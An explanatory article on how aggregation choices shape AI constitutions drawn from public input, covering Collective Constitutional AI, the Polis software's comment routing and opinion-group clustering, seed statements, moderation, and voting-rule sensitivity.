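# How the aggregation procedure shapes AI constitutions drawn from public input

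## What a public AI constitution is and why the counting method matters

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or steer a model. Developers usually write their own. A public constitution instead starts with people outside the company, who vote on proposed rules or propose some themselves. Somebody then turns the results into a text that a training process can use. This takes many steps, and most of them can reasonably be done in more than one way.

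### How a constitution trains a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Constitutional AI on an older method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people compare pairs of responses from a model, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces many of those human comparisons with automatic ones.

The developer needs a set of prompts and two candidate responses to each. A grader model receives each pair with a principle, usually phrased "Choose the response that is more X", and picks the response that fits better. The developer uses many of these choices to train a preference model, which can score any response. Reinforcement learning then makes the AI model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Every comparison that uses a principle includes its exact wording, so the editing of a public constitution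 matters as well as the voting.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution that Claude used in 2023, drawing on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its October 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company said that writing the values down had shown how large a part its staff played in choosing them. It wanted to try a constitution based on the preferences of people who did not work there. It partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public input on AI, to create Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI).

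The two conveners invited a sample of US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography, to help pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, open-source software on which participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add statements of their own. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report 1,002 participants, 1,127 contributed statements and 38,252 votes. That works out at about 38 votes per person. (The average of 34 per person that they give matches the number of votes per statement.)

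The steps were to recruit a sample, write seed statements, collect votes and new statements, moderate, sort the voters into opinion groups, score each statement, apply a cut-off, merge similar statements, reword them as principles, and train a model on them.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one drawn from public input and one written in-house. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

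CIP wrote that the project might be one of the first times that members of the public had, as a group, intentionally directed a language model's behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which looks at alignment through legal theory, treats the public model's good performance as a pointer towards more democratic alignment. But a model's good performance is little evidence of who chose its principles. Huang and colleagues are more careful, and try to avoid any strong claim that their participants' input represents the will of the US public. They also describe the scoring, merging and rewording of statements as "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that another team could reasonably have made differently, and they suggest that future work test how much these choices matter.

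A few months earlier, OpenAI had started a broader search for methods with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a programme of ten $100,000 grants for teams to design and test democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, and OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding for the time being.

### What has reached deployed models

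As of late 2026, no deployed model is known to have been trained on a constitution drawn from public input. CCAI's public model was a research model about the size of Claude Instant, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. However, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the CCAI research for it.

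Claude's current constitution has a different origin. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons and that it uses at several stages of training. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and its announcement mentions no public vote. The acknowledgement in *Claude's Constitution* credits people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models.

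OpenAI has come closer to letting public input change a document it uses. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate responses to prompts. Where their rankings departed from the Spec, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to it. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to make, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation.

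For the Swiss open model Apertus, the order was reversed. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it. Because most people will accept many different texts, a survey of this kind can show that people accept a text but not that they would have chosen it over another.

### The same ballots, three different winners

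Aggregation turns many individual answers into one collective result. For a public constitution, the aggregation procedure covers every step between the answers and the result, including grouping voters, scoring, setting a cut-off and merging.

Suppose nine people rank three possible rules for how a chatbot should respond to a medical question. Rule A is to decline and refer the user to a doctor. Rule B is to give general information with a warning. Rule C is to answer as fully as possible. Four people rank the rules A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

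| Method | How it counts these nine ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Only first choices count: A has 4, C has 3, B has 2 | A |
| Runoff | B has the fewest first choices and drops out; its two voters move to C, which beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
| Borda count | A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1, a third place 0: B gets 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, A gets 8, C gets 6 + 2 = 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | Each pair of rules meets head to head: B beats A by 5 to 4 and beats C by 6 to 3 | B |

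The voters' rankings are the same in every row, and only the counting method changes. People use all four methods and can defend them. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first, but here five of the nine voters rank that option last. The runoff guarantees that the winner has a majority over its final opponent, but here it eliminates B, which would have beaten either finalist. Borda uses the whole ranking, but its totals depend on how many points the convener gives each place and on which other options are on the list. Pairwise majority finds the option that no rival can beat, but there may be no such option. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

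*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of problems, no method can meet six modest requirements together. Roughly, the method should accept any set of answers in which each participant is consistent, and it should return a consistent result. It should treat all participants alike and favour neither answer when the group is split between two. It should decide each issue using only the answers on that issue, and extra support for a result should never overturn it.

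The theorem does not apply to problems that are "simple" in a technical sense. Separate yes-or-no votes on unrelated statements, like those CCAI collected, largely avoid the difficulty it describes because each statement can pass or fail independently. CCAI runs into other difficulties when a convener has to fit the approved statements into a list of limited length, or wants support from several groups of voters and not only from an overall majority.

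A developer also cannot avoid using a voting rule by declining to aggregate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work on models that learn from many people's preferences and reports that the usual training objectives implicitly apply a voting rule, most notably the Borda count. A company that trains on pooled human comparisons has therefore often used something close to the method in the third row of the table, whether or not anyone there chose it.

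The methods differ because they measure different things. One finds the rule that most people put first, while another finds the rule that would win a vote against each of the others, and the ballots can't determine which of these a convener should look for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that consensus rules, equal weighting, random choice and rules that protect the worst-off express different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice among them may itself need participatory or institutional justification. In CCAI, participants voted on what a chatbot should do, but the conveners chose how to count the votes.

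### In what sense did the public choose?

If a defensible change of method changes the principles, it is unclear in what sense the public chose them. The political scientist William Riker held that votes cannot reveal a popular will at all. A more moderate view is that the answer depends on how much changes. The more reasonable methods a principle gets in under, the less its inclusion depends on the convener's choice of method.

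Sensitivity is how much the selected principles change when one step of the procedure changes and the answers stay the same. Suppose the nine voters above are choosing two rules for a constitution. Plurality selects A and C, while pairwise majority selects B and C, so whether A or B is included depends entirely on the method.

The counting method matters less when people agree more. Had all nine voters put A first, all four methods would have picked A. CCAI's participants agreed on most things, but the counting method could still have affected the result, because the conveners needed a list of limited length and had to decide which of many popular statements were popular enough to include. On group-aware consensus, the score they used, the median statement scored 0.70 and the effective cut-off was 0.723. Because the cut-off was so close to the median, small changes in the score could move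 statements across it.

Two exercises can also produce different constitutions for reasons unrelated to the counting method, and it is easy to misidentify the cause.

A public constitution depends partly on who is asked. CCAI recruited only US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. If a sample in Kenya or Japan preferred other principles, neither result would be a mistake, because each would reflect a different public.

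Different questions also get different answers, even from the same people. CCAI asked people to vote on general rules, whereas OpenAI in 2025 asked them to rank concrete responses. Someone can endorse a rule and still dislike what it implies in a particular case, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to implement it. A difference between the results of two such exercises may therefore reflect what people think.

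The remaining source is different counting of the same answers, and it is the only one that sensitivity measures. Recent evidence suggests that it matters in Polis, the software CCAI used. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) took the final votes from 112 Polis conversations and sorted the participants into opinion groups again. Polis regroups people repeatedly during voting, starting each round from the previous round's result. Gelauff left out that history and kept the engine's other settings. The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in 9. Gelauff does not say that the new groupings are better. The study also leaves open how many statements would have entered or left a constitution, because a count of groups does not translate directly into a count of principles. But group-aware consensus multiplies one figure for each group, so a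 change in the groups can change the order of the statements.

In practice the three sources overlap a little. Polis uses the votes already cast to set the probability that a participant sees each statement next, so some of the counting happens while people are still answering. Participants who know the counting rule may also vote with it in mind, in which case recounting their votes under another rule does not show how they would have voted under that rule.

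The sections below follow the fixed order in which a convener makes these choices. They cover choosing the participants and the statements, sorting the participants into opinion groups, scoring each statement, setting the cut-off and selecting the set, then merging and rewording the statements and training the model. Later sections cover exercises that asked people for something other than votes on rules, sensitivity tests on real votes, and what a convener may honestly say about the result.

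## Choosing the participants and the statements they vote on

CCAI's participants contributed 1,127 statements, but the conveners scored only 275. Before scoring, the conveners had decided who could vote and written the first 21 statements, and the software had picked which statements each person saw. These choices are harder to undo than a scoring rule because reversing them would require votes that people never cast.

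### Who could take part

The conveners hired the survey company PureSpectrum to recruit the sample. They had to use the company's demographic categories, so they could not balance the sample by race.

People who wanted to join first answered two multiple-choice questions, one about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and one about which news articles they had read in the last four months. Only those who picked generative AI both times were invited. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because a March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But someone who had heard of ChatGPT, or even used it, would not have been invited if they hadn't talked about it in the last month. Balancing the sample doesn't fix this, because it can correct the number of sixty-year-olds, but they will still all be people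 who read and talk about AI. A larger sample wouldn't fix it either, though it would reduce sampling error.

In its announcement, CIP called the participants "a representative group of 1,000 Americans" and did not mention the screening. A more accurate description would be US adults who followed generative AI, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. CCAI did not include other Americans, so it is unknown whether they would have chosen different rules.

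Huang and colleagues explain in Anthropic's announcement that the conveners screened participants because, in pilots without the screen, confused participants submitted off-topic text. One entry began "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". Other ways of teaching people about the subject had not solved the problem. But the problem is mainly with writing statements, which is harder than voting on them, so a convener could let everyone vote and screen only the people who want to write.

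CCAI required participants to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. This reduced the number of duplicate and nonsense statements.

The team also removed "invalid participants" afterwards, but neither the paper nor the announcement explains what made a participant invalid. The published chart of CCAI's two opinion groups adds up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the final sample, apparently because it uses data from before the removal.

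### Seed statements

Seed statements are those the convener writes before voting begins. They give the first participants something to vote on and examples of usable statements. In CCAI's pilots without seed statements, participants often proposed ideas outside the scope of the exercise.

Seven of CCAI's 21 seed statements came from principles in Anthropic's own constitution, such as the one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. The team wrote the others to cover a range of views and made some controversial on purpose. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

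Gelauff's August 2026 study of Polis conversations shows how common this is. Gelauff searched the web for public mentions of Polis and downloaded the voting records that conveners had left open, which gave 271 conversations after removing duplicates. The main analysis covers the 119 conversations with at least 100 voters and a clear voting period, which include about 6.5 million votes. The dataset is far larger than those in earlier studies of single conversations, but it is not a random sample. It contains only public conversations that a search could find, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. The records also omit when moderators acted, so Gelauff inferred these times from the votes. Because nobody assigned conveners to different settings, the study can show correlations but can seldom establish causation.

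The median convener in these conversations wrote 23 seeds, close to CCAI's 21. Seeds were less popular than participants' statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from other people, 70.1% of opening seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of participants' statements that moderators had approved. Voters disagreed in 29.4% of votes on opening seeds and 17.0% of votes on participants' statements.

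Part of the difference may arise because some conveners, including CCAI's, deliberately write divisive seed statements to find out where people disagree. Participants may also imitate the agreeable statements they have just seen. The comparison also favours participants' statements because moderators had already removed many of the weaker ones. Still, a convener's statement does not automatically win support, and conveners have more influence over which questions people vote on than over how they vote.

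### Moderation

CIP alone moderated the statements in CCAI, using criteria the team had set beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible, or about product features instead of values. Where it could, it reworded a statement instead of removing it, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

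That left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original number. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the number removed for each reason. Participants lost few ideas if most of the removed statements were duplicates, but they may have lost some that mattered to them if many were removed as "irrelevant".

The team's examples show how hard relevance is to judge. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because a constitution cannot give a model fresh news. It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, because that concerns access to a product, not the model's behaviour. It kept "AI should be an ordained minister", which the voters rejected. The reasons for the three removals are understandable, but whether an AI should report crimes is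 also a question of values, on which many people would have strong views. The technical reason also stops applying once models can send reports. Because CIP removed the statement, nobody knows whether participants wanted a model that informs on its users.

Other Polis moderators also reject many statements. In the conversations Gelauff could classify, participants submitted 37,366 statements, and moderators approved 38% of them, rejected 45% and left the rest undecided. A few large conversations raise the overall rejection rate. The median rate was 14% in conversations where people could vote on nearly every statement, and 30% in those with far more statements than anyone could answer. CCAI's rate of about 76% is much higher than any of these, though its rejected statements may include more duplicates than usual.

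In Gelauff's data, moderators seem mostly to have removed statements that voters found unclear or beside the point, rather than opinions that were unpopular. Some statements collected votes before a moderator rejected them. Among those with at least ten votes from other people, agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower than for comparable statements in the same conversation. People who passed accounted for 6.7 points of that gap, and the increase in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. However, this comparison leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted, and about half of the conversations used strict moderation, in which no statement appears until a moderator accepts it.

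The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, warns moderators in its guidance *Extremism* against removing views merely because they seem extreme. It points out that Polis exists partly to find out whether an opinion is extreme, and that half the population may turn out to share it. It makes an exception for abuse and hatred. CCAI's criteria are consistent with this advice, since none of them mentions extremity. Statements that a moderator considers out of scope are harder cases, because the convener defines the scope.

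### How many of the votes are missing

If each of CCAI's 1,002 participants had voted on all 275 statements, they would have cast 275,550 votes. They cast 38,252, enough to cover at most 14% of that total. The actual coverage is probably lower, because some votes may have gone to statements that CIP later removed. An average statement therefore had at most about 139 voters, and the other participants' opinions of it are missing.

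CCAI's vote table was bound to be mostly empty because participants could finish after 40 votes, which cover less than 15% of the 275 statements. Without moderation, the votes they cast would have filled about 3% of a table with all 1,127 statements. With 80 statements, they could have filled up to 48%. A convener who admits more statements lets participants raise more ideas but learns less about each one.

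In Gelauff's conversations, people cast a similar number of votes whether the set of statements was small or large. The median participant cast 33 votes in a first visit when the set was small, covering 93% of the statements, and 27 votes when it was large, covering 15%. A convener can plan for roughly thirty votes a person and work out from that how many statements the sample can support.

Averages can also hide how little some people voted. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), which tests selection methods on 18 Polis datasets, reports that often up to a third of voters responded to only one statement, frequently their own, while a few voted on hundreds. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) studies what a selection method can still guarantee when most votes are missing, and uses estimates to fill in the missing votes for its experiments on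 Polis data.

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that person as agreeing with it, without asking. It does the same for the convener's seed statements. Yet people may submit a statement to see others reject it or to find out what others think. Gelauff estimated how authors would have voted on their own statements, using their earlier votes and how other people's votes on the same statements were correlated. This was possible for 6,980 statements, and the estimate was that the author would have disagreed with 18.5% of them. The method is rough, since it predicted only slightly more support from authors for their own statements than for the next statement they voted on. The result therefore suggests that some automatic votes are wrong, but 18.5% is not a reliable measure of how many.

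One wrong vote moves the agreement rate by less than a percentage point when there are 139 votes, but by 14 points when there are seven. A convener can avoid this by deleting the automatic votes before scoring, or by asking authors to vote.

### How Polis picks the next statement

When most votes are missing, it matters which ones are missing. Polis shows participants one statement at a time and selects the next one for them, a method its makers call comment routing. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software favours statements that help place people on the map of opinion, that may build consensus, that are new and that few people answer with "pass". Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) list similar aims in *Polis*, the paper that describes the system.

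Gelauff took the actual formula from the source code. For a statement with A agree votes, P passes and S votes of all kinds, it works like this:

1. Calculate a smoothed agreement rate, a = (A + 1) / (S + 2), and a smoothed pass rate, p = (P + 1) / (S + 2). The added numbers give a new statement a rate of one half on both, and they keep either rate from reaching zero.
2. Calculate importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a. E stands for extremity, the statement's distance from the centre of the two-dimensional map that Polis makes from the votes. It is larger for statements that separate the opinion groups.
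3. Multiply importance by a bonus for new statements, 1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5). The bonus is 9 for a statement without votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.
4. Square the result. This is the statement's weight, and the higher the weight, the likelier the software is to show the statement next.

The formula gives a statement more weight for agreement, with no matching increase for disagreement. Suppose two statements have ten votes each, all agreeing with the first and all disagreeing with the second. Nobody passed, so p is 1/12 for both. They also have the same bonus and, we assume, the same extremity. Only a differs, at 11/12 for the popular statement and 1/12 for the unpopular one. The popular statement's importance is therefore 11 times as high, and squaring makes its weight 121 times as high. After 30 votes each, with the same unanimity, a is 31/32 and 1/32, and the popular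 statement's weight is 31 squared, or 961, times as high.

Such unanimous cases are rare. If one group splits eight votes to two and the other splits two to eight, the ratio is 9. The table shows the formula's results for several statements when extremity is zero.

| Votes so far | Smoothed agreement rate | 1 minus smoothed pass rate | Bonus | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 | 5.06 |
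| 10 agree | 11/12 | 11/12 | 3 | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 6/12 | 11/12 | 3 | 1.89 |
| 10 disagree | 1/12 | 11/12 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3 | 0.0004 |

Passing has an even stronger effect than disagreeing, because it lowers two terms at once. If the first few people who see a statement find it confusing and pass, hardly anyone else may see it. *Semi Randomly*, the Computational Democracy Project's short note on routing, says that any admitted statement might appear to any participant at any time, to ensure an even spread of votes. Any statement can appear, since no weight ever reaches zero, but with weights this far apart the votes will not be spread evenly.

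The formula changes how many votes each statement receives, but people can still vote as they like on the statements they see, so it doesn't simply inflate agreement. It does make misleadingly poor early results less likely to be corrected than misleadingly good ones. If the first ten voters happen to dislike a statement that most people would support, few others will see it and the poor result will stand. If they happen to like a statement that most people would reject, many others will see it and their votes will bring its result down.

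Polis has not always used these weights. Before January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same priority. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made the priorities equal again, so conveners in that period ran a different procedure without choosing to. Gelauff sees the bug as a natural experiment. If routing is the main reason participants' statements win so much agreement, the figures should differ for conversations held while the bug was active. Nobody has yet made that comparison, which requires knowing which conversations the bug affected.

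CCAI ran in 2023, when standard Polis used the weights. But CCAI used a modified version, and its published accounts do not make clear whether it kept the formula. The paper describes the 30-vote minimum as a change and gives no routing weights. In Anthropic's announcement, Huang and colleagues mention the Polis routing algorithm as one reason some participants may not have seen ideas similar to their own. This suggests that CCAI used some form of routing, but does not show which. The team released its anonymised data, so somebody could check it for signs of the formula, such as far fewer votes on statements that people disliked early on.

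### Did CCAI's seeds matter?

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference to the result, because there were 275 statements in the end and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds.

A comparison of the seeds with the final constitution partly supports them. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear among its 75 principles, either alone or merged with other statements. The cut-off lay just above the median score, so slightly under half of all the statements can have passed it. Seeds were therefore no more likely to get in than statements in general. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's constitution got in, which is a higher rate, but seven is too few to conclude much from.

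For five of the nine seeds, participants had written something similar. The seed against racist or sexist statements, for example, was merged with two others, including "AI should not encourage racism". These five ideas would probably have reached the constitution without the conveners' help. The published list of merged statements shows no similar statements for the other four, which concern threats and aggression, human rights, torture and slavery, and giving information only when confident that it is valid. Participants may have proposed these too, since CIP removed duplicates before the merging. But the conveners supplied the wording, taking three of the four from Anthropic's own constitution.

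Some of the overlap between the public constitution and Anthropic's in-house one exists because the team based some of the seed statements on the in-house constitution. Both constitutions contain the sentence "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", which came from one of these seeds. The announcement's first example of a public principle that resembles an in-house one, about human rights, came from another. The effect on the total is small. If half of the 75 principles overlap, removing all five that came from in-house seeds would lower the share from 50% to about 46%.

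The paper also presents seed statements, which the public voted on but did not write, as examples of what the public thought. Both of the "conflicting public statements" it quotes, on the common good and individual liberty, are seeds. So is the principle about confident information, which the paper uses to show that the public model responds differently from the in-house one.

The argument about exposure is weaker than the argument about numbers. If CCAI kept the Polis formula, a popular seed would have kept being shown to participants long after the first voters had left. A seed with 95 agree votes, 3 disagree votes and 2 passes would have about 1.8 times the weight of a statement with 21 agree votes, 6 disagree votes and 3 passes, if their extremity were equal.

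The first participants to write statements had to vote on all the seeds beforehand, since fewer than 30 statements were available. The paper credits the seeds with helping participants write useful statements. The seeds may also have influenced what participants wrote about. Measuring that influence requires more than one run. A convener could randomly assign participants to two conversations with different seeds and compare the statements they propose.

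On the available evidence, the claim is reasonable for the constitution as a whole but too strong for a few individual principles. Nobody has tested it for the ideas that participants later proposed.

### What to fix and publish in advance

Gelauff recommends that conveners decide deliberately, and preferably in advance, which statements they will admit, and that they document the policy. A convener who has already seen the votes can choose rules that favour a preferred result, even without meaning to. CCAI did better on this than many exercises. It set its moderation criteria beforehand and later published its screening questions, seed statements, data and many of its judgement calls.

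A convener should publish the following before voting opens:

- the population that the sample should represent, the screening questions, and the grounds for removing a participant later
- every seed, with its source, so that readers can tell the convener's ideas from the participants'
- who will moderate, and the criteria, with examples of borderline statements that would stay in and that would go
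- the planned number of statements, given about thirty votes a person, and the fewest votes on which the convener will score a statement
- a closing date for new statements, early enough for late ones to reach that minimum
- the routing rule and the exact version of the software, with any changes to it
- whether automatic votes by authors will count

During the exercise, the convener should log each removed statement with the time and the reason, and record which statements each participant saw. Standard Polis exports do not include the times of moderation decisions or what people saw, so the convener has to set up this logging before the first vote.

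## Sorting participants into opinion groups

CCAI's conveners wanted to favour statements that people with different outlooks supported, rather than simply count how many people agreed with each one, so they first had to find out which outlooks there were. Polis does this by putting people who voted alike in the same opinion group. It uses only their votes, not information such as their age, party or region.

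### From votes to groups

Suppose six people vote on four statements about a chatbot. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, record an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. A dash marks a missing vote.

| | Refuse risky requests | Answer adults in full | Be polite | Make jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cleo | +1 | – | +1 | – |
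| Dan | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Eve | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Finn | −1 | – | +1 | – |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The later steps need a number in every cell, so Polis fills each gap with the statement's average vote. Cleo therefore gets 0 for full answers. This is a poor guess, because Ana and Ben, who also want the chatbot to refuse risky requests, both reject full answers, and Cleo probably would too. Polis records a pass as 0 instead of filling in the average. If Cleo had passed on politeness, that 0 would set Cleo apart from the others, who all voted +1, whereas a missing vote would have been filled in as +1.

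Principal component analysis then turns the table into a map. It first subtracts each statement's average, which leaves only the differences between people. All six people want politeness, so the politeness column becomes all zeros and doesn't affect the map. Two groups can therefore be far apart on a Polis map and still agree on most statements.

The analysis next finds the weighted combination of votes that varies most between people. Here, people who want refusals don't want full answers, and vice versa, so the combination is 0.79 × (vote on refusing) − 0.62 × (vote on full answers). This becomes the horizontal axis and captures 65% of the variation in the filled-in table. The vertical axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this example, it is just the vote on jokes, which captures 29% of the total variation.

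Ana is now at (1.40, 1), Ben at (1.40, −1), Dan at (−1.40, 1) and Eve at (−1.40, −1). Cleo, at (0.79, 0), and Finn, at (−0.79, 0), are closer to the centre because they voted on fewer statements. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by the square root of C/V, where C is the number of statements and V is the number that person voted on. Cleo voted on two of the four statements, so Cleo's position is multiplied by √(4/2), or 1.41, and moves out to (1.11, 0).

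K-means clustering then divides the people on the map into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until nobody changes group. Suppose k is 2 and the first centres are at Ana and Finn. Ben and Cleo join Ana, while Dan and Eve join Finn. The centres move to (1.31, 0) and (−1.31, 0), nobody changes group, and the calculation stops. (For speed, Polis first sorts people into 100 small clusters and then groups the clusters.)

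Polis chooses the number of groups, k, by trying several values and comparing their silhouette coefficients, which measure how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A coefficient near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and one near 0 means people are on the border between groups. In the example, two groups score 0.52, three score 0.33, and four and five score lower, so two is the best choice.

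A map of real votes leaves out far more of the variation than this one does. Small and colleagues' main example is a 2015 conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan. The horizontal axis captured 22% of the variation and the vertical axis 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. The two groups were still easy to interpret, since one supported Uber and the other opposed it, and the organisers had invited both Uber drivers and taxi drivers. A flat map can show a large, obvious division, but it may miss smaller ones.

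### Choices built into the software

Polis divides participants into between two and five groups. The upper limit is lower in very small conversations, but it was five in every conversation that Gelauff analysed. Polis can't choose a single group, because the silhouette coefficient needs a second group for comparison. Even if a thousand people voted at random, Polis would divide them into at least two groups.

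Polis also leaves out people who cast few votes, since they would otherwise pile up around the centre of the map. The usual minimum is seven votes, though Gelauff found that Polis also keeps people with fewer votes if they have voted on every available statement. Small and colleagues call seven "somewhat arbitrary", and The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and notes that the minimum is sometimes stricter. In the Uber conversation, 1,238 of close to 2,000 participants remained after this step. The minimum probably mattered less in CCAI, because participants had to vote on about 40 statements to finish.

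Filling in missing votes with a statement's average gives statements with many votes more influence on the map. Suppose two statements each divide their voters evenly, but everyone voted on one and only 14% voted on the other. The first contributes about seven times as much variation, because everyone who skipped the second is placed exactly at its average. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements collect more votes than late ones, so a convener's seed statements can shape the groups out of proportion to their number.

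They also call their correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc", and in 2021 they reported a bug in it. The software treated statements that moderators had removed as if every participant had voted on them, which brought the correction close to 1 for everyone. They planned to fix this, but it is unclear from CCAI's published accounts whether its version had the fix. Without the fix, the effect would have been large, because CCAI's moderators removed about 850 statements. For someone who voted on 38 of the 275 remaining statements, the correction should be about 2.7, but the bug would make it about 1.1. People who voted less than others would have stayed too close to the centre, where it is hardest to tell which group they belong to.

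When a moderator rejects a statement, Polis sets all the votes on it to zero. If a moderator rejects "Refuse risky requests" in the example, Ana, Ben, Dan and Eve end up at the four corners of a square, with Cleo and Finn in the middle. Dividing the square by views on full answers, which puts Ana with Ben, then fits the votes as well as dividing it by views on jokes, which puts Ana with Dan.

The grouping Polis reports may depend on its earlier calculations. Each update starts from the axes and centres of the last one, so Polis would probably keep Ana and Ben together, as they were before the rejection. A fresh calculation could just as easily put Ana with Dan. Polis also changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best four times in a row. This keeps the display steady for participants, but it can make the final groups depend on the order in which people voted.

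### Repeating the calculation

When Gelauff left out this history, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations and rose in most of the others. The table shows the changes.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Conversations with four or five groups rose from 8% to 24% of the total. Twelve conversations reached the upper limit on the number of groups in the recomputation, and some of them might have split further without that limit. A finding such as "the public divided into two groups" therefore often depends on how Polis computed the groups as well as on how people voted.

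The 70 matches are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because two calculations can both find two groups but put different people in them. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups themselves from the exported data but could not meaningfully do so. The export contains the final state but not earlier states or update times, and Gelauff ran into several bugs in the code.

The export also lacks some of the labels that a recalculation needs. Conveners can add meta-statements, which are about the participants themselves ("I currently own a cat"), and Polis excludes these from the grouping. According to the documentation for valency_anndata, a software package for working with Polis data, the official export doesn't identify them. Votes on rejected statements also stay in the exported files, although Polis didn't use them. Gelauff's dataset contains 180,944 such votes, 89% of which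 people had actually cast. Anyone who runs the calculation on the full export therefore uses different data than Polis did.

Principal component analysis in Polis begins from random numbers, but the random start rarely affects the result. Gelauff compared six random starts across 180 conversations and found that they gave identical groups in 97.8% of cases. All six runs used the same votes, the same limits and the same treatment of missing votes, so a convener can tell from them that the calculation is repeatable, but not whether the groups would stay the same if any of those were reasonably changed. Repeating the calculation also can't recover the history that the export leaves out.

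### CCAI's two groups

CCAI used the standard Polis method and found two groups. Huang and colleagues' chart shows 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, counted before the removal of 92 invalid participants. They write in Anthropic's announcement that the final numbers "differ slightly", but neither account gives the final size of each group. If everyone else stayed in the same group, Group B made up between 29% (if all 92 came from it) and 39% (if none did) of the final sample.

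Since Polis always reports at least two groups, finding two is not by itself evidence that participants were divided. The votes on individual statements suggest that they mostly weren't. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed.

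Polis describes a group by finding statements on which its members voted differently from everyone else. If 80% of the group agrees with a statement and 40% of the other participants do, the ratio of the two shares is 2. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence and shows the statements with the highest results. Huang and colleagues chart the statements that most distinguished the CCAI groups, and the shares of agree, disagree and pass votes differ widely between groups. However, these large differences don't prove that the groups are real. Polis sorted people by their votes and then picked the statements on which the groups differed most, so it would find some differences even if everyone had voted at random.

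In the text of their paper, Huang and colleagues name two statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups, one on the common good and one on individual liberty. The groups therefore seem to have differed at least partly over a familiar political question. Both were seed statements supplied by the conveners, and with different seeds the same participants might have divided along another line, or less clearly.

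Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid suggesting that their participants spoke for particular demographics, so they don't report whether Group B was older, more conservative or more rural than Group A. They did publish their data and grouping calculations, so other researchers can examine CCAI's groups more closely than those in an ordinary Polis export.

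### Groups found from votes and groups set in advance

A convener can also define the groups before anyone votes, using characteristics such as party, age or region. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) similarly compared AI users with non-users in its report on a forum about AI chatbots that Meta held in several countries. Non-users were much less willing to accept offensive chatbots, and the gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after participants discussed the issues.

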